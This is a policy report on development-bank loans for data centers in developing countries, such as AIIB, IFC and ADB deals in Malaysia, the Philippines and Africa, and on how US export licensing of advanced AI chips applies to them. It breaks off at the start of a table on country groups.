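# Development Finance for AI Data Centers in Low- and Middle-Income Countries under Chip Export Controls

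## Compute, lenders and chip licenses: the basics

Development banks lend for projects in low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income line), recently including data centers. Some of these data centers will run artificial intelligence (AI), which needs specialized chips. US companies, above all Nvidia, design the most capable chips, and the US government requires licenses for many sales abroad, mainly to keep the chips from China. The lending and the licensing developed in separate institutions with separate aims, but both apply when a data center has a development loan and its computers need a US license.

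One such place is in southern Malaysia, where the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) approved $125 million on April 23, 2026 for the first 60 megawatts of a data center campus that should eventually reach 120. BytePlus has contracted for the entire first phase, according to *Malaysia*, AIIB's public summary of the project. BytePlus sells cloud and AI services to businesses and belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

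The summary covers dust, water and workers' complaints at some length but has nothing on chips. If BytePlus wants to install its own advanced Nvidia chips there, the seller needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, for two separate reasons. First, the tenant has a Chinese parent, and since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Second, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. That rule took effect on November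 19, 2026, almost seven months after AIIB approved its financing.

### What a data center holds

An AI data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling plant they need. The World Bank Group paper *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the chips and the very fast links connecting them, the facility that houses them, and the outside network of submarine cables and fiber that carries users' requests in and answers out. An ordinary data center cannot simply swap its computers for AI chips, because AI chips draw far more electricity per rack and give off more heat.

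The building and the chips in a data center often belong to different companies. In colocation, the arrangement most relevant to development lending, a specialist firm buys the land, secures the power permits and builds the electrical and cooling systems. Tenants rent the space and install their own computers. Many of the largest tenants are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

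The industry measures data centers in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips a building can run. Aykut and colleagues also identify installed power capacity, rather than the size of the building alone, as the main driver of capital spending. The Malaysian figure of 60 megawatts refers to "IT capacity", the power that reaches the computers themselves. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100 chips, a 2022 design still used as a benchmark, draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. Sixty megawatts could therefore run about 47,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer because storage and network equipment also use power.

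The chips cost much more than the loan. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips sell for $30,000 to $40,000 each, according to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. They also draw more power, so the same building might hold about 30,000 of them, at a cost of $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion, or seven to ten times what AIIB approved. A development bank can help to finance a data center without paying for any chips, but it still depends on their arrival because the tenant has no use for the building without them.

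AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by having thousands of chips process a large body of data in parallel, often for weeks. The chips must be close together, connected by fast links, and have uninterrupted power. Inference is running the finished model to answer each request from a user or a program. One answer uses very little energy, but billions of requests a day can add up to more energy than the training took. Aykut and colleagues see little opportunity for most developing economies in training but a good deal in inference, which can be spread over many regional sites and already drives most of the demand in Asia and Latin America. The distinction is less helpful to a licensing officer, since the same chip can do both.

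### Who has compute, and who can rent it

Compute means the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. No public source measures it well, so the World Bank relies on proxies, chiefly the megawatts of colocation data centers. By that measure, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's capacity in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. The Bank's chapter also gives shares of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful listed supercomputers, which can be compared with shares of output and population.

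| Percent of world total | Colocation capacity | Top-500 supercomputer capacity | GDP | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | nearly 40 | about 50 | 27 | 4 |
| China | 7 | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| All other low- and middle-income countries | 16 | 1 | 19 | 65 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1 | 0 | 2 | 16 |

Low- and middle-income countries have very little data center capacity for their population. The gap is much smaller relative to GDP, at least for colocation, where these countries, excluding China, have 16 percent of the capacity and 19 percent of the output. The shortage therefore seems to reflect lower incomes more than a problem specific to data centers, although sub-Saharan Africa's share of capacity is below even its small share of output. The gap is much wider for supercomputers, which resemble AI clusters more closely than typical colocation data centers do. Both proxies are imperfect.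 Colocation figures exclude the data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves and include power used by ordinary servers. The supercomputer list depends on owners volunteering their machines, and the World Bank thinks it understates China's capacity. The Bank calls the findings indicative.

The averages also don't show that a few countries receive most of the new investment. Aykut and colleagues name Malaysia, India and Brazil as the developing countries that attract the most foreign investment in data centers. Nigeria and South Africa have each attracted more than $5 billion since 2020, but activity in most of Africa remains sporadic.

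A country without data centers can still use AI, because compute travels well. A hospital in Lusaka can send a request to a model in Frankfurt. The United States supplies an estimated 87 percent of the world's cloud exports, yet in 2023 about 84 percent of those US exports went to high-income countries, 14 percent to upper-middle-income ones and 2 percent to lower-middle-income ones. The share of low-income countries rounded to zero. So the poorest countries are not renting abroad what they lack at home, or not in amounts that the trade statistics catch. (Those statistics catch rather little. They put US cloud exports at $8.3 billion in 2023, which is 4 percent of the revenue of the three biggest providers.)

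One reason to keep some computing near its users is that distance adds delay, though this is the easiest reason to exaggerate. Light travels about 200 kilometers through glass fiber in a millisecond, so a data center 6,000 kilometers away adds at least 60 milliseconds to each round trip. Users are unlikely to notice this in a written answer that takes several seconds to appear. The delay can matter a great deal in live speech recognition or robot control, two examples the World Bank gives.

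Renting spares a small user the cost of chips, buildings and spare capacity, and suits intermittent work, but it can be expensive for heavy, steady use. The World Bank quotes $98 an hour for an Amazon cloud machine with H100 chips. That machine has eight chips, so each costs roughly $12 an hour. At that rate, renting one chip continuously would cost over $100,000 a year, several times its purchase price. Long contracts lower the rate, but a government or company with constant demand may well find it cheaper to own.

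Some countries legally require certain data to stay within their borders, regardless of cost. Data held abroad also falls under the host country's laws, which worries governments when it includes tax files or medical records. Governments can address this concern without building data centers at home. Estonia, for example, has kept backups of critical data since 2017 in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where it owns the hardware and the site has the legal protections of a conventional embassy.

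### The lenders

A multilateral development bank belongs to many governments, which supply its capital and vote largely in proportion to their shares. The bank can borrow cheaply because they back it, and it lends the money on. The United States is the largest shareholder of the World Bank, and China is the largest in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The United States never joined AIIB, so it had no say over the loan for the Malaysian campus, although it has a decisive say over the chips. The African Development Bank and the Asian Development Bank work the same way in their own regions.

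The World Bank Group works through several legally separate institutions. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends to middle-income governments, and the International Development Association (IDA) gives the poorest governments grants and loans on easy terms. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) finances private companies. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures investors against political risks such as expropriation.

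IFC handles most commercial data centers, and its recent projects show that AIIB's is not unusual. In May 2024, IFC (2024) announced a loan of up to $150 million for the first phase of a 300-megawatt campus in Malaysia. It approved about the same amount in December 2025 for a 52-megawatt data center in Bangkok, according to IFC's *Evolution DC TH* (2025). w.media's *IFC approves US$ 175 million financing for AirTrunk's data centers in Johor* (2026) reports that a package of up to $175 million for the operator AirTrunk was awaiting signature in July 2026. The package covers a fully leased 150-megawatt site in Malaysia and a 270-megawatt site next door. The article does not name the tenants, whose identities matter a good deal under the American rules.

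Some development lenders answer to one government. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends to private projects, insures them and buys shares in them to promote both development and American foreign policy. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands have comparable institutions. Export credit agencies, such as the US Export-Import Bank (EXIM), finance foreign buyers of their own country's goods, which for a data center can include the servers as well as the equipment around them. These agencies exist to support exporters at home, though their financing may also lead to development in the buyer's country.

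### How a US export license works

BIS first controlled advanced AI chips in a rule of October 7, 2022, which its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised. Both rules amended the Export Administration Regulations, the general US code for goods with civilian and military uses. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The seller or shipper normally applies. BIS consults other departments and then approves the application, often with conditions, or refuses it. The building's owner and the owner's bank need not be involved in this process.

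Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but US export law can still govern a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia through the foreign direct product rule. The rule can cover an item made abroad if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Nvidia's main manufacturer, uses American design software and machines, so its advanced AI chips are covered. The version for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that reach in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign company that ignored the rule would risk losing access to American technology, which no advanced chipmaker can easily do without.

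The regulations also apply to a chip after its first sale. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and a change of user or use within one country can be an in-country transfer. Either may need a separate license. For example, a distributor in Singapore that sells servers to a data center in Malaysia is re-exporting them. If the Malaysian owner later hands them to a different tenant, that may be an in-country transfer.

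Renting computing power was long an exception to the chip export controls. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not obtain a chip could therefore rent one in someone else's data center. ByteDance arranged to do this on a large scale through a cloud operator in Malaysia, and Nvidia did not object, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The November 2026 rule narrows the exception. It remains unclear how BytePlus would have equipped the AIIB-financed site, and the law treats a tenant that rents its chips from a third party differently from one that buys them.

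When a license is necessary, the chance of getting one depends on the review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without a set starting point, while under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. Few companies apply under a presumption of denial. When BIS moved some chip sales to China from that policy to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

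That change, made in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets a Chinese company seek case-by-case review for Nvidia H200 chips shipped directly from the United States to China, subject to outside testing, quantity limits and other conditions. The rule kept the presumption of denial for the same company's data center in Malaysia. Under that policy, BytePlus would face a less strict review for a site in China than for the one AIIB is helping to build.

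### Measuring a chip

The January 2026 rule sorts chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), the main measure of capability in US export rules. TPP is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. TPP includes the bit length because a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, at lower precision. A count of operations alone would therefore make the same hardware look twice as powerful.

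An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

At 16 bits, the chip performs about half as many operations per second, so multiplying that number by the bit length gives almost the same result. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros in the data, but the rules ignore that figure. The strictest controls start at 4,800 TPP, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area. The more lenient review of sales to China is limited to chips below 21,000 TPP that also meet a limit on memory speed.

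Adding up the TPP of all the chips in a data center allows conversion between megawatts, which lenders use, and TPP, which licensing officials use. Sixty megawatts of H100 servers have about 745 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives 790 million as the initial quota for an entire country under the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced and has now removed. The November 2026 rule sets a far lower threshold for data centers that serve Chinese companies: 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s, or about one megawatt.

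## How development lenders finance data centers, 2020 to 2026

Development lenders moved into data centers from telephone and internet networks. In *IDA in Focus*, the World Bank's Illango Patchamuthu traces the Bank's digital work from an infrastructure and telecoms unit in 1995 to what is now its Digital and AI Vertical. In February 2021, IFC bought $100 million of a $620 million bond from Liquid Telecom, an African company that owned both fiber networks and data centers. The same year, DFC decided to lend up to $300 million to Africa Data Centres, which Quartz's *US DFC bets $300m on Africa's demand for data storage centers* describes as Liquid's data storage arm.

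DFC planned to provide 70 percent of the $428.6 million in total funding, based on figures in its *Public Information Summary*. The company would use the money to buy and expand data centers in South Africa and Kenya and then enter other African markets, for a total of seven sites in five countries. DFC paid out the first $83 million in August 2022. The expansion should add about 31.3 megawatts in three years, according to Engineering News' *US DFC disburses $83m to African data centres* (2022). That is roughly half the capacity of the first phase of the Malaysian campus that AIIB is financing.

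AIIB took a less direct route in October 2021, when it approved $150 million for Keppel Data Centre Fund II, a private equity fund. According to AIIB's *Multicountry*, the bank is a limited partner, so it supplies money while the fund's manager chooses the data centers.

IFC's $100 million loan to Raxio in April 2025 was closer to what DFC had done. DatacenterDynamics reports that Raxio is developing data centers in Ethiopia, Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Ivory Coast, Tanzania and Angola, and had already borrowed from the French development lender Proparco and the Emerging Africa and Asia Infrastructure Fund. The law firm Haynes Boone (2025), which advised Raxio, called the loan IFC's largest digital infrastructure investment in Africa to date, though IFC's share of the Liquid bond had been just as big. Raxio builds to the Tier III standard, which requires enough spare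 power and cooling equipment to allow maintenance without a shutdown. Tier III is usually associated with 99.982 percent uptime, or about an hour and a half offline per year.

In Asia the lenders turned to much larger sites, often for a single tenant. IFC's 2024 loan in Johor, in southern Malaysia, was an early case. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) started smaller, with a $26.8 million loan in August 2025 for a 25.6-megawatt colocation site near Bangkok. It was ADB's first data center loan, according to w.media's *ADB to fund data center in Thailand* (2025). The site's owners, the Thai companies Gulf and AIS and Singapore's Singtel, expect to lease most of the space to technology and AI companies, according to REGlobal's *ADB, GSA ink deal for green data center in Thailand*. By July 2026 ADB aimed to mobilize up to $20 billion for data infrastructure and related projects by 2035.

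### How a deal comes together

A developer needs a site and a promise of electricity before it can raise much money, because a lender that commits earlier risks financing a data center that has no power. In Johor, the Amsterdam developer Yondr signed an electricity supply agreement in August 2023, and power reached the site in March 2024, according to the trade publication Capacity (2024). IFC approved its loan that same month.

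The developer also needs an anchor tenant, a customer that commits to most or all of the space, usually before construction. The tenant's rent repays the loan. If the tenant is a hyperscaler, the lenders can rely on the credit of a very rich company instead of a forecast of local demand. The Malaysian developer Sime Darby Property signed a lease worth 2 billion ringgit in 2024 with Pearl Computing, a multinational technology company's subsidiary, and later that year another worth up to 5.6 billion, according to The Star's *SimeProp to develop additional data centres* (2024). Such a lease removes most of the risk of an empty building, but repayment of the whole loan then depends on one tenant's ability and willingness to stay.

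The borrower is normally a company whose only business is the data center. Yondr's borrower was Yellowwood Properties, a wholly owned subsidiary, according to IFC's *Yondr MY DC 2023* (2023). Lenders take security over the company's building and lease, and problems elsewhere in the developer's group are less likely to affect them.

The first phase in Johor, with 96 megawatts of capacity, was estimated to cost $874 million, according to Early Warning System's *YONDR MY DC 2023 (IFC-49145)* (2024), an entry in a public database of development bank projects. IFC would lend $150 million and other lenders up to $450 million, leaving at least $274 million, or 31 percent, for the owners to put in as equity. Owners take the first losses, so their equity protects the lenders. The loans were senior, so the borrower must pay them before any other debt.

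IFC lent in two stages, starting with a $50 million bridge loan, which covers a developer's costs until longer-term money arrives. In December 2024 it committed the other $100 million, and six private institutions joined, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and a BlackRock infrastructure investor. IFC (2024) announced that the combined financing came to more than $900 million. That exceeds the total cost estimated a year earlier, although the first phase had grown only from 96 to 98 megawatts.

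IFC published its plan for the Johor loan on December 8, 2023, approved the loan on March 11, 2024, signed it on March 27 and paid out money on April 12. Before approval, the lender assigns the project an environmental and social category. Category A is for projects with potentially severe effects, and B is for those with limited and manageable ones. Every loan to an individual data center for which the lender has published a category, from DFC's in Africa to AIIB's in Malaysia, is in category B.

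Lenders can also refinance a company's existing debt. NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications group, runs 237 megawatts of data centers in India and is building another 105. IFC is lending it about $150 million in rupees for new data centers and planned to raise about $100 million from other lenders to replace existing debt with longer loans, according to IFC's *NTT India Loan* (2026). Longer loans spread repayments over more years of rent, and borrowing in rupees protects a company with rupee income if the currency falls against the dollar.

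A developer that lacks equity may need quasi-equity, also called mezzanine finance. This is typically a loan that the borrower repays after the senior loans but before the owners get anything. The lender charges more for accepting this lower priority. The senior lenders gain extra protection against losses, and the owners keep a larger share of the company than if they had sold stock.

A guarantee is a lender's promise to pay if the borrower does not. ADB used one in July 2026 alongside its investment of up to $75.8 million in a sukuk for Sime Darby's data centers, according to w.media's *ADB invests US$ 75.8 million in Sime Darby Property data center sukuk* (2026). A sukuk is an Islamic bond that pays investors a return from underlying assets instead of interest. Bank Islam Malaysia is to buy the parts of the sukuk that an ADB trust fund guarantees, according to The Star's *Sime Darby Property's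 new economy venture launches RM2.6bil sukuk programme* (2026). The guarantee moves the risk of nonpayment on those parts from the bank to the trust fund.

MIGA's insurance covers political risks, such as a government seizing a data center, breaking a contract with its owner or stopping the owner from converting local revenue into dollars. It does not pay out if the data center fails to attract customers. The World Bank Group's best-known digital case is in telecom. When Ethiopia opened its phone market to competition, MIGA issued $1 billion in guarantees. According to Patchamuthu, IDA's Private Sector Window, which uses aid money to support private investment in the poorest countries, covered the first $76 million of possible losses. This "first-loss" layer makes it easier to insure a project that private investors would otherwise consider too risky.

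Many poorer countries have no hyperscaler ready to sign a lease. The World Bank wants governments to act as anchor customers by committing to buy data center or cloud services for several years. IBRD can lend governments the money to buy these services, and MIGA can guarantee the long-term commitments. In Romania, IBRD is helping the government move up to 60 applications, including payment and procurement systems, to the cloud. Long-term purchase commitments give developers predictable income, but they transfer the risk of weak demand to taxpayers, who may have to pay for capacity that ministries do not need.

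### YCO Cloud in the Philippines

YCO Cloud, a Philippine data center company, had 17 employees when IFC reviewed it. The Ynchausti family owns 82 percent, and the conglomerate SM Investments is a minority shareholder. In May 2026, IFC proposed $20 million in quasi-equity for the parent company and up to $150 million in senior loans for its data centers (IFC 2026). w.media's *IFC approves US$ 170 million financing to Philippines data center firm* (2026) reports that the World Bank Group's board approved the package on July 28, about seven weeks after the date first planned. The senior loans go to separate project companies, and IFC will be among the first creditors they repay. The $20 million goes to the parent, which depends on what those companies have left after paying their own lenders.

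According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine data center boom attracts $170-million IFC investment* (2026), the whole project should cost $1.054 billion. IFC's share is therefore:

170 ÷ 1,054 = 16 percent

The senior loans account for 14 percentage points of that, and the quasi-equity accounts for 2. YCO must raise the other $884 million from its owners, other lenders or perhaps the future tenant.

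The cost per megawatt is harder to establish. YCO has built two data centers in Batangas province with a combined 50 megawatts and plans a third site, in Bataan province, of 250 megawatts for a single tenant, according to IFC's *YCO Catalyst*. If the budget covers all of this:

$1,054 million ÷ 300 megawatts = $3.5 million per megawatt

That cost per megawatt is suspiciously low. The first phase in Johor came to $9.1 million per megawatt on IFC's original estimate. The law firm Milbank (2026) reports that Digital Edge, a Singapore-based developer, plans to spend $4.5 billion on 500 megawatts near Jakarta, or $9 million per megawatt. Digital Edge's joint venture in Thailand comes to about $10 million per megawatt, based on the $1 billion investment plan and 100 megawatts in w.media's *Digital Edge and B.Grimm Power secure Thailand's largest data center loan* (2026).

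Part of the gap could come from how YCO counts megawatts. IFC expects the sites to draw 1.35 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers (a power usage effectiveness of 1.35). If the 300 megawatts are total power, only 222 reach the computers, and the cost rises to $4.7 million per megawatt, still about half the Johor figure. More likely, the $1.054 billion pays for only part of the 300 megawatts, since IFC describes a pipeline that YCO will develop over five years. At the Johor price, $1.054 billion would buy about 116 megawatts.

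Public support for the project also goes beyond IFC's 16 percent. The industrial park and the government will build a power line, a water plant and a wastewater plant exclusively for the Bataan site, according to Manila Bulletin. It is unclear how much of that cost the tenant will repay through its rent or electricity bill.

### Who pays for the chips

The main loans and investments since 2021 total $1.49 billion of the lenders' own money. Several of the amounts are upper limits. A dash marks an unavailable figure or tenant.

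| Date | Lender and recipient | Location | $ million | Megawatts | Tenants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | DFC, Africa Data Centres | South Africa, Kenya and others | 300 | 31 | Various businesses | DFC, Engineering News |
| Oct. 2021 | AIIB, Keppel fund | Mostly emerging Asia | 150 | – | – | AIIB |
| 2024 | IFC, Yondr (now Vantage) | Malaysia | 150 | 98 | – | IFC |
| Apr. 2025 | IFC, Raxio | Several African countries | 100 | – | Various businesses | DatacenterDynamics |
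| Aug. 2025 | ADB, GSA | Thailand | 27 | 26 | Mostly technology and AI companies | w.media, REGlobal |
| Feb. 2026 | IFC, NTT | India | 150 | 105 | Various businesses | IFC |
| Apr. 2026 | AIIB, Epoch Digital | Malaysia | 125 | 60 | BytePlus | AIIB |
| May 2026 | IFC, AirTrunk | Malaysia | 175 | 420 | – | w.media |
| June 2026 | IFC, Sify | India | 71 | 103 | Hyperscalers, businesses, AI cloud firms | IFC |
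| July 2026 | IFC, YCO Cloud | Philippines | 170 | 300 | One for the largest site | IFC, w.media |
| July 2026 | ADB, Sime Darby | Malaysia | 76 | – | Pearl Computing | w.media, The Star |

IFC's Bangkok loan of December 2025 would add about $150 million. Malaysia alone accounts for $526 million, more than the $400 million for Africa.

The African loans are for ordinary colocation, where banks, phone companies and ministries keep their servers. Some of the newer Asian sites are clearly for AI chips. IFC (2026) says the Indian operator Sify will build its two data centers for "AI ready workloads", with advanced cooling. Vantage Data Centers agreed in 2025 to buy Yondr's campus in Johor and advertises cooling that brings liquid directly to the chips, according to GIC (2025), the Singaporean fund that helped pay for the purchase. Most of the other sites are hard to classify, because "AI-ready"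 has no fixed meaning and a tenant can fill part of a building with AI chips and the rest with ordinary servers. Any total for development lending to AI data centers would therefore be a guess.

A development bank may never pay for chips, even at an AI site, because colocation tenants bring their own. At the Blackwell prices and power needs given earlier, the 96 megawatts first planned in Johor could power about 48,000 chips worth $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion, roughly twice the $874 million cost of the building. Servers and network equipment would add to the tenants' costs. IFC's $150 million is 17 percent of the cost of the building but only about 6 percent of the cost of the building and chips together.

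Aykut and colleagues list two Latin American plans that differ even more in cost per megawatt. CloudHQ expects to spend $4.8 billion on a 900-megawatt campus in Mexico, or about $5 million per megawatt. OpenAI and Sur Energy have proposed an AI complex in Argentina of up to 500 megawatts for up to $25 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. Chips may not explain the whole difference, because the Argentine budget may include nuclear reactors as well as computers, and the project so far has only a letter of intent.

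Buildings also suit development lenders better than chips do. A building with a good power connection can earn rent for decades, whereas a chip loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones appear. Commercial banks will still lend against chips if the borrower is strong enough. In September 2026, Citi, ING, Natixis, QNB and UOB agreed to lend up to $3.1 billion to Zankore, a company backed by Nvidia, to install Nvidia chips in Indonesia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*). That is more than twice the combined total of the lenders' own money in the table. Nvidia's support presumably reassured the banks, and a local company in Mozambique would be unlikely to get the same terms.

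### How much investment there is, and where

The development loans are small beside total investment. Aykut and colleagues give these figures for data centers in countries below the high-income line:

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, $ billion | 10.4 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 | 31.0 | 23.2 |

They put the level for 2026 at more than $25 billion. The loans and investments listed above that IFC, AIIB and ADB approved or signed in 2026 total about $770 million, or 3 percent of that. The lenders would also count the money they bring in from others. For Sify, IFC put up $71 million and aims to mobilize up to $300 million more, although its project disclosure, *Sify Data Center* (2026), gives about $244 million.

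Most new data centers in these countries are in Asia, led by China, Malaysia and Indonesia. Investment in Latin America and South Asia has grown quickly since 2022. Aykut and colleagues break down investment by region in dollars, using announcements of foreign direct investment from 2016 to September 2025, including those in rich countries. The totals below are sums of their figures.

| Destination | Announced investment, $ billion | From North American companies |
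|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 336 | 199 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 244 | 133 |
| North America | 98 | 20 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 49 | 35 |
| Africa | 33 | 13 |
| Middle East | 29 | 20 |
| Emerging Europe | 10 | 6 |

African companies account for $8 billion of the African total, about a quarter. No other region has any investment from them.

Announcements are a poor guide to construction. Chinese companies announced $41 billion for Brazil in 2025, according to the same paper, but the data behind the table include only $6 billion from all of East Asia for all of Latin America up to September, so nearly all the Brazilian money must have appeared in the last three months of the year. The $41 billion also exceeds the $23.2 billion that the first table shows for all low- and middle-income countries in 2025, so the two series must count different things. Aykut and colleagues warn that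 companies may delay or cancel some announced projects.

### Electricity and water

Investors look for reliable electricity, good fiber links, available land and predictable rules. Many of the countries with the least computing capacity lack reliable electricity. South Africa's rolling blackouts make its data centers less dependable, and Viet Nam's power shortages in 2023 showed that its grid was too weak for the steady demand of a large AI site. A loan for a data center building does not fix the power supply, so someone must also pay for power plants and transmission lines.

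IFC expects YCO's sites to use 2.1 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. All the data centers in Africa used about 1.5 million in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures reproduced by Aykut and colleagues. In East Asia and the Pacific outside China, the agency expects data center demand to rise from 48 million megawatt-hours in 2024 to 101 million in 2030. IFC cites estimates that data centers' share of India's electricity could rise from less than 1 percent to about 3 percent by 2030.

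If electricity supply does not keep up with data center demand, households and small businesses may face more outages or higher prices. Regulators can make data centers pay for the grid capacity they need. Texas requires large users to share the cost of grid expansion, and Oregon has a separate tariff for them so that residential customers do not bear that cost. Governments in poorer countries may be less willing to impose such charges because they are competing with their neighbors for the investment.

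Financing data centers also conflicts with climate targets. Aykut and colleagues cite projections that emissions from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia will increase severalfold by 2030, because both countries still depend heavily on fossil fuels. Like many operators, YCO has contracts for renewable electricity to cover all its use, so IFC counts its emissions as zero. This is fair if the contracts lead to new solar or wind farms, but if YCO buys the output of existing ones, other customers will have to use more coal and gas.

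Data centers' water use is a local problem. AirTrunk expects its two Johor sites to use around 910 million liters when full, presumably per year (Oladimeji, 2026, *IFC to Invest Up to $175m in AirTrunk Data Centers in Johor*). Evaporative cooling saves electricity but consumes water. Some liquid cooling systems recirculate water and may need less. The Malaysian project that AIIB is financing will use a hybrid system. When AIIB approved the loan, the building was nearly complete, but the plan for finding alternative water sources and avoiding conflicts over water was still to come.

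The category B rating looks most doubtful for YCO's Bataan site. IFC assigned it before YCO had assessed the site's environmental and social impact. The plan calls for 250 megawatts, groundwater wells, and a new transmission line, and there are homes less than a kilometer away. IFC does require YCO to do the assessment and to include the power line and water plants, because they serve only this site. A higher category would have meant closer scrutiny before the board's decision.

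### Whether private money would have come anyway

Development banks are supposed to finance what the market would not, or to improve what the market would do, a principle they call additionality. This is harder to show for data centers because private investors are so keen to fund them. In *Mobilising private capital to scale digital infrastructure in Asia*, AIIB's chief partnerships officer, Hun Kim, writes that private money naturally goes to computing and cloud services, while basic internet connections in poor and rural areas remain short of funds. He thinks development banks should attract private investment and avoid competing with it.

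IFC's financing of AirTrunk is hard to reconcile with that advice. AirTrunk's main shareholders are the private equity firm Blackstone and Canada's public pension fund, and tenants have already contracted for all of its first site in Johor. For the second site, AirTrunk borrowed $2.325 billion from 30 institutions, including IFC. IFC's entire package of up to $175 million, which includes equity and money for the first site, equals less than 8 percent of that loan. IFC's regional infrastructure director replied, in effect, that development capital can make such projects use energy and water more efficiently. That may be true, but most of the other lenders were joining a green loan with the same environmental conditions, and they could very likely have covered IFC's part.

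The AIIB loan raises a similar doubt. AIIB's *Project Mercury* (2026) lists mobilizing private capital among the project's aims, but when AIIB approved the loan, BytePlus had already contracted for the whole first phase and construction was almost finished. The owner, the investment firm Actis, may have started building because it expected the loan, which had passed AIIB's first review in November 2024, but it evidently had another way to pay the builders in the meantime. NTT's Indian company had borrowed from JBIC, Japan's state-owned international bank, in March 2025 (*Loan for Data Center Business of NTT Group in India*, 2025), so IFC was not its only source of public money.

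The lenders have a better answer in Johor, where the World Bank says IFC provided early financing that was not available from commercial lenders and later brought them in. IFC paid out money in April 2024 and the six private institutions joined in December, which is consistent with that account. An executive at Vantage, the current owner, also credits IFC's early loan with making the project possible. But both are interested parties, and Yondr already had an electricity agreement when IFC published its plan. The commercial lenders might have joined once power reached the site, even without IFC. At most, the loan probably saved Yondr some months, which can be valuable in a fast-growing market.

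Raxio is the most convincing example. Few commercial banks would offer long loans for data centers in Mozambique or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and IFC itself needed cheap money from donors and IDA's Private Sector Window to make the terms workable. The objection to AirTrunk hardly applies here, but the same subsidy might do more good if it paid for internet connections, which many people in these countries still lack.

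Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, said in October 2026 that the availability of capital was "not really an issue", according to EconoTimes' *World Bank's Banga Sees Less AI Funding Hesitation in Emerging Markets* (2026). He was speaking of investment in emerging markets generally, including roads and bridges, and noted that the Bank had mobilized $112 billion in the past year, about three times as much as three years earlier. His remark could be read as an admission that public money is unnecessary, though his figures suggest that private capital is plentiful because the Bank has learned to bring it in. Mobilization totals cannot show which reading is right, because they count private money that accompanies a development loan whether or not the loan attracted it.

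IFC also claims a benefit that does not depend on a shortage of capital. It says it will help YCO meet international standards for energy efficiency and sustainability in the Philippines. It estimates that the project will avoid 1.4 million tons of carbon dioxide a year compared with typical grid-powered data centers in hot climates. This comparison assumes that, without YCO, someone else would have built less efficient data centers to do the same computing. If so, IFC's money makes the Philippine data centers cleaner but adds little to the world's supply of computing. If nobody would have built them, the loan adds computing capacity but does not avoid those emissions.

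## Chip licensing reaches developing countries, 2022 to May 2025

The first American controls on AI chips hardly affected the countries where development lenders now finance data centers. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and certain machines for making them. BIS had concluded that China's military and intelligence services would use AI for faster decisions, logistics, radar, electronic warfare and autonomous weapons, and that Chinese authorities would use it for mass surveillance. It gave companies little notice so that Chinese buyers would have less time to stockpile equipment.

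Buyers in Viet Nam, Pakistan or Kenya could still order the same chips without a license, including any who planned to pass them on to China.

### The country groups

In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement to countries on three of its existing lists. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo. BIS exempted a few countries, such as Israel, that it also lists as partners. The table shows World Bank borrowers in each group, based on the lists in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

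| Group | World Bank borrowers | License review from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
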